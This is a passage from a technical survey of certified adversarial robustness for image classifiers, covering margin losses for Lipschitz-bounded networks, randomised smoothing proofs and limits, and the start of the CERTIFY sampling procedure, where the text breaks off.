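A network can satisfy a Lipschitz bound and still have almost useless certificates. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions. For the ResNet-56 described above, this division would leave the accuracy and the tiny certified radii unchanged.

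The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. A softmax computes the probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. A larger margin always lowers this loss, but by how much depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes multiplies its scores by 100 before the softmax. A margin of 0.05 then gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, so a larger margin would barely lower the loss, yet the certified radius is only 0.035.

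Without the multiplication, the same margin gives a probability of 51%, and training keeps enlarging the margin. But training also keeps enlarging margins that are already large enough. Béthune and colleagues show that when the scores are small on the softmax's scale, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average margin. They also prove that a classifier with the largest possible average margin can misclassify almost half of its inputs, even if the two classes never overlap. A useful loss therefore has to specify how large a margin is enough.

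### Losses with a target margin

Certifying an image at radius ε requires the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by at least √2·Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, the three usual radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Take a 1-Lipschitz network that scores a picture of a cat at 0.9 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.21. If the developers want a radius of 0.28, the margin is 0.1 too small. The hinge loss is exactly this shortfall:

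max(0, L√2ε − M).

Its gradient raises the cat score and lowers the dog score by equal amounts, leaves the truck score unchanged, and is zero once the margin reaches 0.4.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before the softmax and divides all scores by a temperature t:

−t log p, with p = exp((F_y − m)/t) / [exp((F_y − m)/t) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j/t)].

Here y is the correct class, F_j is the score of class j, and m is typically L√2ε. After subtracting m, the cat score in the example is 0.5, below the dog's 0.6, so the loss still penalises the network even though its answer is already correct. The loss is 0.25 at temperature t = 0.25 and 0.13 at t = 0.1, and it approaches the hinge loss of 0.1 as t approaches zero. With a higher temperature, training lowers the scores of more rival classes and continues to widen the margin after it has reached the target. According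 to Brau and colleagues, this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification itself into a classification problem. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class, written ⊥, whose score is

F_⊥ = max_{j≠y} F_j + L√2ε,

where y is now the class with the highest ordinary score. This is the highest score that the runner-up could reach, relative to the winner, under a perturbation of size ε. The extra class therefore wins exactly when the bound cannot certify the picture. In the example, F_⊥ is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 at radius 0.28, which beats the cat's 0.9. At radius 0.14 it is only 0.8, so the cat wins and the picture has its certificate.

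GloRo then applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, and ⊥ is never the correct answer. It recomputes the product of the layers' norms during training instead of fixing L at 1, so the optimiser can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by raising M. A deployed GloRo network can return ⊥ to signal that it has no certified answer. Leino and colleagues prove that any other answer is certified, provided that L is a true upper bound, which their original code did not always ensure.

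The extra class puts pressure on only one rival at a time, and in a problem with many classes that rival keeps changing. Hu and colleagues tracked the runner-up for each training picture in their 2023 work on ImageNet. In the first 100 passes through the data, it changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of pictures on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA, gives every rival its own offset:

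−log [exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε_i K_i)].

K_i is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of y and i, which is √2 in the example, and K_y is zero. ε_i is the radius the network has already achieved against class i, limited to between zero and the target. The dog's radius is 0.3/√2 = 0.21, which raises its score by 0.3 to 0.9, level with the cat. The truck's radius would be 0.57, but it is capped at the target of 0.28, so its score rises by 0.4 to 0.5. If the network ranks a rival above the correct class, that rival's offset is zero and the network first has to learn the right answer. The optimiser must treat the offsets as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the dog's adjusted score would equal the cat's whatever its original score, so the original score would not affect the gradient.

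On Tiny-ImageNet, replacing a GloRo loss that balances accuracy and robustness with EMMA raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 28.8% to 30.3%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.1 percentage points, as one would expect if the changing runner-up was the problem.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from the idea that a bounded network has only so much margin to distribute. The logit-annealing loss of their network, BRONet, is

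−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is computed as in the offset loss, with an offset of 2 and a temperature T of 0.75. The new factor, (1 − p)^β with β = 5, shrinks as the correct class pulls ahead. Compare the cat picture with an easy one whose correct class leads both rivals by 1.6. Without the factor, the gradient on the correct class's score is 83% as large for the easy picture as for the cat. With it, the figure is 52%, so more of the training effort goes to the picture that needs it.

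The table gives the size and direction of the push each loss applies to the three scores in the cat example. L is fixed at 1, and the target radius is 0.28 for the losses that use one.

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | +0.54 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Hinge | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Offset 0.4, temperature 0.25 | +0.63 | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| GloRo | +0.70 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
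| EMMA | +0.63 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| Logit annealing | +1.30 | −0.86 | −0.44 |

GloRo pushes the dog score down four times as hard as the truck score, and EMMA only one and a half times as hard.

A better loss brings modest gains. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.258 with plain cross-entropy and 0.284 with logit annealing. Plain cross-entropy did reasonably well at this scale of scores, so it doesn't always lead to tiny certificates. A third loss, which rewards every extra unit of margin equally, reached 0.275 but spread the radii more unevenly. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, logit annealing raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at radius 0.14 and lowered it by 0.5 points at 0.42. On ImageNet it added 1.2 and 2.1 points.

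### Whether the constraint itself lowers accuracy

Lipschitz-bounded networks classify fewer unperturbed pictures correctly than ordinary networks do, and the bound is the obvious suspect. For classification, though, the bound alone rules out very little. Suppose that pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and let the score of class i be

F_i(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest picture of class i).

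Each score is 1-Lipschitz, because moving x changes its distance to anything else by at most the distance moved. A picture of class i scores 0 for its own class and at most −2r for any other, so its margin is at least 2r. The gap between two 1-Lipschitz scores shrinks by at most twice the distance moved, which gives a certified radius of at least r. No classifier can guarantee more, because two pictures from different classes that are exactly 2r apart cannot both have certificates larger than r.

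Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can classify separated classes without error, and they cite evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST are separated. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows how complicated a boundary such a network can fit but does not measure the size of the certificates. Leino and colleagues show that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, some other classifier certifies the same points at the same radius with a single global constant. They add that training may not find that second classifier.

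Using the distance-based classifier requires knowing where all the pictures of each class are, including those outside the training set. So although the argument shows that accuracy and certified robustness are compatible, it doesn't show that training on 50,000 examples can achieve both.

### What bounded networks can express

A network built from standard layers may be unable to approximate a function even though that function exists mathematically. The main tool here is a theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse about families of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Such a family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that set as closely as one likes if it has two properties. First, it contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points, and any two values no further apart than the points, some member takes those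 values at those points. One can then approximate a target by taking members that agree with it at pairs of points and combining finitely many of them through maxima and minima.

Sorting activations meet the first requirement, since sorting a pair outputs its maximum and its minimum. Béthune and colleagues state a version of the result for l2 distances between inputs. This version requires each row of the first weight matrix to have a length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to add up to at most 1. Practical networks use orthogonal matrices instead because these matrices work better, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

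Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU layers have the same power when they include a residual term. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer x − 2Wᵀσ(Wx) turns (x₁, x₂) into (max, min), so it sorts the two values. Stacks of residual ReLU layers can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many flat pieces, and these functions can approximate any other 1-Lipschitz function. Their first theorem allows unlimited width and depth but does not explicitly limit the first linear map, which makes the Lipschitz bound hard to enforce in practice. The second adds constrained linear maps between the layers and needs a width of only d + 3 for d input values, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10, though the depth is still unlimited.

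Murari and colleagues extend their single-output result to lists of scores, but only with a family of networks that no longer guarantees the Lipschitz bound. This matters less for classification, because one could train a separate single-output network for each class, which is all the distance scores above need. For the usual design, in which all the scores share their layers and the list as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, it remains open whether networks that guarantee the bound can approximate such lists. None of these results puts an upper limit on the depth needed or implies that gradient descent will find the right weights.

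### Optimisation and slack in the certificate

If suitable networks exist, training may be failing to find them. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the low accuracy to developers leaving the temperature at its default. After tuning it, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. However, they present this as one end of a trade-off, because the settings that raise accuracy also shrink the certificates.

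The effect of depth is clearer evidence of an optimisation problem. Hu and colleagues (2023) trained plain convolutional networks with EMMA on CIFAR-10. Going from 6 to 12 blocks lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 64.0% to 59.2%, and with 18 blocks training failed to converge. A deeper network of this kind should be able to represent at least as much as a shallower one, so the loss of accuracy suggests a training problem. With their linear residual blocks, which pass gradients through more easily, certified accuracy was 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.6% at 6, 12 and 18 blocks.

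Certified accuracy can understate a classifier's robustness. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on a BRONet with a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42. The network classified 62.6% of the pictures correctly under attack. The gap of 22 points includes pictures that are robust but have margins too small to prove it. At radius 0.14, the gap is 6 points.

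### Capacity

A network may also be too small. Hu and colleagues (2023) cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it at all, where d is the number of input values. Lai and colleagues argue that a low Lipschitz constant itself limits capacity. They prove that the average margin loss on the training set cannot fall far below the error rate on new data, unless the network is flexible enough to fit random labels. This limits how much better training results can look than test results, but it doesn't imply that the test error must be high. Their bound on flexibility is also too loose to be informative. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, whose pixel vector has a length of about 28, the bound is about 14 at a margin scale of 2, while the margin loss never exceeds 1. Their measurements are more persuasive, because no training picture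 reached a margin above 2.0 even when they increased the reward for margin.

The most direct test of capacity comes from LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1, which is much larger than the radii usually used for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The results below are ordered by approximate parameter count.

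| Parameters | Depth 32, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (depth 8) |
| 128 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (depth 16) |
| 256 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (depth 32) |
| 512 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (depth 64) |
| 1 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (depth 128) |

Widening the network adds about two points for every doubling of the parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Clean accuracy also rises with width, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Deepening the network works equally well up to 32 blocks, then appears to stop helping.

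The last figure for depth is doubtful, though, because the same paper reports 28.9% for the same depth of 128 and width of 2,048 in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters. If 28.9% is right, depth was still helping. Under either figure, increasing width helps more than increasing depth, since the best of the five designs in that comparison had 32 blocks and a width of 4,096.

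### Data

Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy when training data is scarce. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and add images generated by a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. With these added images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 54.9% at the same radius, and a network twice that size reached 55.8%.

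Generated images also help other networks. Brau and colleagues put the gain at up to 8 points of certified accuracy, and BRONet gained more than that on CIFAR-10 at the two larger radii tested. Adding 4 million generated images raised its certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 0.14, 10.2 at 0.28 and 12.0 at 0.42, though some of this may be because its developers also switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, which already has over a million training images, adding 2 million generated ones raised certified accuracy by only 3.1 points at radius 0.14.

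*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why robustness should need so much data. Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. Brau and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5 points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set.

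Generated pictures seem to help less than that rule suggests. Adding 4 million of them to 50,000 real ones is more than six doublings, which should add about 30 points, but BRONet gained only 8 to 12. Either generated pictures improve the network much less than new real ones would, or the rule stops holding as the training set grows. Adversarial training has also had diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they had used.

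## The guarantee behind randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no limit on a network's weights, layers or Lipschitz constant. The base classifier f can be any function that assigns a class to every input, even one whose output is partly random. The certificate depends only on the noise and on how often f returns each class when that noise is added to the input.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

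For an input x, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The last condition means that ε adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Let A be the most probable class, p_A its probability and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an l2 size below

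R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g.

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. It is 0.5 at t = 0, 0.84 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 2.33. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A). The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

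Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a picture as "cat". The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. It falls to 0.64 if the share is 90%, and to 0.13 if the share is 60%. As the share approaches 100%, the radius grows without limit. Gaussian noise can reach any point in the input space, so the probability of "cat" can be 1 only if f classifies almost every input as "cat".

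The formula remains valid if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. This matters because both probabilities have to be estimated by sampling.

A perturbation moves the picture in one direction, so its size should be compared with the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. With σ = 0.5, this means comparing a certified radius of 1.16 with 0.5. The full noise vector is much longer than the perturbations it protects against, about 194 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but that length is spread over 150,528 directions, one for each value in the image. For the same reason, the number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

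### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

The proof is easiest with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of the original picture form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and those of the perturbed picture form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. We know that f returns A on a share p_A of the original cloud, and we want to show that it returns A on more than half of the shifted cloud. Since we know nothing else about f, we have to consider the worst case, so we look for the region that contains the least of the shifted cloud among all regions that contain a share p_A of the original.

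At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

exp[(δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²].

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The region that contains a fixed share of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

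No other region with the same share of the original cloud has a smaller share of the shifted cloud. Let t be the ratio at the boundary of the half-space. Any other region with the same original share must leave out part of the half-space and replace it with points beyond the boundary. The points it leaves out have ratios of at most t, and the points it adds have ratios above t, so the exchange can only raise the share of the shifted cloud. This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for telling which of two distributions a sample came from, and it implies that the worst base classifier is also the best test for detecting the attacker's shift.

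The rest is arithmetic. Along δ the noise has standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds a share p_A of the original cloud has its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the shifted cloud in the half-space. This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the cat example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the vote from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of length 1.0 can lower it to 63%. At 1.16 it could reach 50%, and the certificate ends.

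With more than two classes, the worst case includes a second half-space, for the runner-up, on the side the perturbation points towards. The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the lowest possible share for A gives the general formula. Knowing p_B can enlarge the certificate considerably. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.45, compared with 0.26 if we did not know p_B and had to assume that the other 30% all went to a single class. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless set p_B to 1 − p_A in their experiments, because they observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class.

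### Why every noisy copy has to count

The proof requires p_A and p_B to be shares of the whole cloud. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that break this rule by discarding some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and taking the vote among the rest. If such a system discards nine copies in ten and classifies 90% of the rest as "cat", the retained cat votes make up only 9% of the cloud. Using 0.9 as p_A in the formula can then produce a false certificate.

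Their smallest counterexample has a single input value and σ = 1. The system labels noisy copies below −1 as 0 and copies above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away. As shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, label 0 gets 18.4% and label 1 gets 13.6%. With these shares, the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

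Khilji and colleagues also found cases where the answer changed within the radius computed this way for AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter. The formula holds for the retained votes if the retained region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two retained points stays inside it. If nothing is known about the region, the retained votes guarantee no radius, even when they are almost unanimous. The safe remedy is to count discarded copies in the total, which needs no further runs of the network.

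### How tight the radius is

A companion theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B at x for which the perturbation changes g's prediction. This classifier is the worst case from the proof, with its boundaries perpendicular to the perturbation. So if we know only p_A and p_B, the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably resists is exactly the l2 ball of radius R.

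That result is about what the vote can prove, and a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with one input value and σ = 1. Let f answer −1 between −0.668 and 0.668, and 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, f answers 1 on 50.4% of noisy copies, so the certified radius is 0.01. The interval captures the largest share of the noise at x = 0, and that share is less than half, so the smoothed classifier answers 1 for every input and its true radius is infinite. Moving the ends of the interval can make the certificate arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary.

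Image networks lie somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, Cohen and colleagues took a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and searched for adversarial perturbations larger than the certified radius R. They used a form of PGD in which each step combined the base classifier's gradients on several noisy copies of the picture, because a majority vote has no useful gradient. Among pictures that were correctly classified and certified, the attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5R and 53% of the time at 2R.

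An attack can miss adversarial examples, so these rates are lower limits on the classifier's vulnerability. For at least 53% of the pictures, the nearest input with a different answer is less than 2R away, so even a perfect analysis could not double the certified radius. For the other 47%, the experiment does not show how much robustness the formula misses. The experiment covers only one classifier at one noise level, but it suggests that the half-space is not an extremely pessimistic model of a real network.

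### Earlier guarantees for the same classifier

Smoothing is older than this theorem. Liu and colleagues, and Cao and Gong, had proposed similar defences without proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues proved the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Their method, PixelDP, adds a noise layer to the network, runs it repeatedly with fresh noise, and averages the scores for each class.

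Differential privacy was developed for databases. It limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of a computation's possible outputs. PixelDP applies the same limit to a small change in a picture. In terms of votes, let P be the probability of some class at the original picture and P′ its probability at the perturbed one. A standard result about Gaussian noise guarantees that

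P ≤ e^β P′ + γ and P′ ≤ e^β P + γ, if σ = (‖δ‖/β) √(2 log(1.25/γ)) and β ≤ 1.

Class A starts at p_A and can fall to (p_A − γ)/e^β, while the runner-up can rise to e^β p_B + γ. Class A therefore keeps its lead as long as p_A > e^(2β) p_B + γ(1 + e^β). The radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that meets this condition for some allowed β. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best choice is β = 1, and the radius is 0.28.

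Li, Chen, Wang and Carin improved on this in 2018 with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It has an adjustable order α. Between the original and the shifted cloud it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and running both clouds through the base classifier cannot increase it. Li, Chen and colleagues then calculated how large the divergence between two sets of votes must be before the winning class can change. Class A keeps its lead if

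α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) < −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = [(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α)).

(The version in Cohen and colleagues' appendix has a wrong exponent, and Khilji and colleagues give the correct one.) In the same example, an order of about 1.4 gives the largest radius, 0.95.

The third proof raises the radius to 1.16, more than four times the PixelDP radius, for the same network, noise and vote. The earlier methods summarise the difference between the two clouds in one or two numbers, then allow for any pair of distributions with the same numbers, including pairs that are easier to tell apart than two shifted Gaussians. Cohen and colleagues worked directly with the Gaussian densities, so their proof doesn't have to allow for other pairs. Salman and colleagues later derived the same radius by showing that smoothing imposes a Lipschitz bound.

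### Other shapes of noise

Gaussian noise produces an l2 ball because it has the same spread in every direction. Noise with another shape protects against differently shaped sets of perturbations. The simplest example is uniform noise, which protects against perturbations of limited l1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

Uniform noise adds to each value a number drawn evenly between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation moves the cube. If it changes a single value by s, a share s/(2λ) of the original cube is left uncovered. If it changes several values, the uncovered share is at most the sum of their separate shares. The vote for A can therefore fall by no more than the l1 size of the perturbation divided by 2λ, and the certified l1 radius is

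2λ(p_A − ½).

Since p_A cannot exceed 1, this radius never exceeds λ. For a fair comparison with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the uniform noise should have the same standard deviation, which makes λ about 0.87. At p_A = 0.6, the l1 radius is 0.17 with uniform noise and 0.13 with Gaussian noise. At p_A = 0.99, it is 0.85 with uniform noise and 1.16 with Gaussian noise. The two radii are equal when p_A is about 0.93.

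In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) studied which noise shape is best for a given measure of perturbation size. They proved that for inputs on which the vote is barely above one half, the best noise has contours shaped like a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. This is a cube for l1 perturbations and a sphere for l2. In their experiments, several alternatives with spherical contours performed about as well as Gaussian noise against l2 perturbations, but none surpassed it.

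For l1, the shape of the noise made a large difference. On ImageNet, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an l1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise, the previous best. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59% and 18% for uniform noise and 39% and 3% for Laplace noise.

Cubic noise does badly against l∞ perturbations, even though an l∞ limit allows exactly the perturbations inside a cube. An l∞ perturbation can shift all the input values at once. Even if each shift moves only a small share of the cube outside its original position, thousands of shifts together move nearly all of it outside. The Wulff crystal for l∞ is a complicated solid that a sphere approximates well in high dimensions, so Gaussian noise is close to the best available choice for l∞ too.

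### What an l2 radius is worth in l∞

Among the perturbations that change no pixel value by more than s, those with the largest l2 size change all d values by exactly s. Their l2 size is s√d. An l2 certificate of R therefore guarantees that the answer is stable when every value changes by up to

R/√d.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 and √d is about 388. A certificate of 1.0 so covers changes of 1/388, or 0.0026, in every value. On the usual scale of 255 steps from black to white, that is 0.66 of a step. The radius of 1.16 in the cat example covers 0.76 of a step.

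An image file stores values as whole levels, so the smallest possible change to any value is one level. Changing every value by one level has an l2 size of 1.52, which neither certificate covers. Covering every change within an l∞ limit of 2/255 would require an l2 radius of 3.04. At a radius of 3.0, the best ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 12%.

The conversion depends only on geometry, so it applies equally to the l2 certificates of Lipschitz-bounded networks. A radius of 1.0 from such a network also converts to 0.66 of a level on a picture of this size. Designers of those networks can avoid the conversion by bounding the Lipschitz constant directly for l∞ distances. It was natural to hope that a different noise distribution would let smoothing avoid it too.

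### Negative results in high dimension

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed that this hope fails for any noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because the independent noise values partly cancel. An attacker who raises every pixel value by s raises the sum by s × d, so an s of only about σ/√d is enough to overcome the noise.

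The shape of the noise hardly affects this argument, since the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian whatever distribution they came from. Using only the variance of the sum, Kumar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the l∞ radius, which for two classes is

σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

In the cat example this comes to 2.3 grey levels, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. So at that vote a better distribution could enlarge the certificate at most about threefold, and no choice of independent noise removes the √d. For a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, they proved a second limit that stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate even as the vote approaches 100%. Uniform noise has a much lower limit, 2λ/d, which is 0.003 of a grey level for λ = 0.87 on a 224 by 224 image, however large the majority.

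These limits apply to a given vote, so one noise distribution could still have an advantage if networks classified pictures more reliably under it. Kumar and colleagues trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 for noise of several shapes and found that the vote for the correct class depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

They concluded that research should turn to noise that adapts to the input. Yang and colleagues ruled out much of this approach with a more general theorem, which covers any noise distribution and lets it vary arbitrarily from one input to the next. The theorem needs some condition on accuracy, because extremely wide noise makes g constant, and a constant classifier is perfectly robust but useless. It therefore requires that, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier produces noticeably different votes. Any scheme that meets this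 condition and uses only the vote can certify an l∞ radius of at most a constant divided by √d. For l1 and l2, the limit is a constant that does not grow with d.

The condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is stricter than it looks for l∞. Two pictures that differ in a single value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at an l∞ distance of 1, so the condition requires their noisy copies to preserve that difference. Recognising a bird does not depend on one pixel value, so a classifier could still be useful with noise that hides the difference.

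### Whether the noise can grow with the picture

Cohen and colleagues had already argued that higher resolution allows more noise. A smoothed classifier for small images can be extended to images with twice the width and height by first averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the larger image can take noise with standard deviation 2σ and still give the base classifier the same distribution of inputs as the small image with σ. The vote is then unchanged, so the l2 radius R doubles. Since √d also doubles, the l∞ radius R/√d stays the same.

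This is correct, and the theorems above don't rule it out because they hold the noise level fixed, either directly or through the accuracy condition. But the certificate with the doubled radius covers the same visible changes as the old one, because enlarging a perturbed picture by copying each pixel into a block of four also doubles the l2 size of the perturbation. The construction also discards all the detail that the higher resolution added.

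Kumar and colleagues tested the argument in two ways. First, they shrank CIFAR-10 to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels and trained a network at each size with σ = 0.12. Larger versions of the same pictures were easier to classify under noise, and the improvement outweighed the loss from the √d factor, as Cohen and colleagues would predict. Second, they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, but the median l2 radius was not substantially larger, so the l∞ radius fell by nearly a factor of √49 = 7. Kumar and colleagues explain that people use high resolution for tasks that need the detail, and noise destroys detail first. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because ImageNet also has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has ten.

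Some later work extends the "curse of dimensionality" to l2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a result by Wu and colleagues for noise that is symmetric about the origin. The result limits the l2 radius to 5/√d times the length that a noise vector stays below with a probability of roughly p_A. For Gaussian noise, this limit is about 5σ at any resolution, because the typical length of the noise is σ√d and the two factors of √d cancel. In the cat example the limit is 2.5, well above the certified radius of 1.16. Higher dimension reduces the l2 radius only if the total length of the noise cannot grow in proportion to √d.

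The remaining way to enlarge the certificates is to measure more than the vote. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a 2023 overview, notes that the l∞ limit applies to methods that use only the Neyman-Pearson argument, and describes two attempts to get past it. One reduces the dimension of the input. The other, double sampling, also collects votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses many more statistics of the base classifier and obtains larger radii, but is 100 times slower than methods that use the vote alone. They also note that their theorem is for two classes. It extends to current certificates for many classes because these treat the top two classes separately, but a method that used the whole distribution of votes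 might avoid the limit.

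## Estimating the smoothed vote by sampling

The radius formula depends on p_A, the share of all possible noisy copies that the base classifier f assigns to the winning class A. This share is the Gaussian probability of the region where f predicts A. For a two-class linear classifier, this region is a half-space, whose probability is a single value of Φ. But a network with n ReLUs can cut the input space into as many as 2^n pieces, and nobody has a workable formula for the combined probability of the pieces where f predicts A. Numerical integration is also impractical, because even two grid points per input value would require 2^3,072 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image.

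Sampling gets round this because running f on each noisy copy is like tossing a biased coin that comes up A with probability p_A, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of tosses, not on the number of pixels. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that sampling is unnecessary if the noise can take only a small number of values, because one can then run f on every possible noisy copy and get the exact vote. This isn't possible with Gaussian noise, which can take infinitely many values.

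### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. Its inputs are f, the picture x, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. The usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and count the answers for each class.
2. Take the class with the most answers as the guess.
3. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count k, the number assigned to the guessed class.
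4. From k, n and α, compute a lower bound p on the guessed class's true share. The bound is valid with a probability of at least 1 − α.
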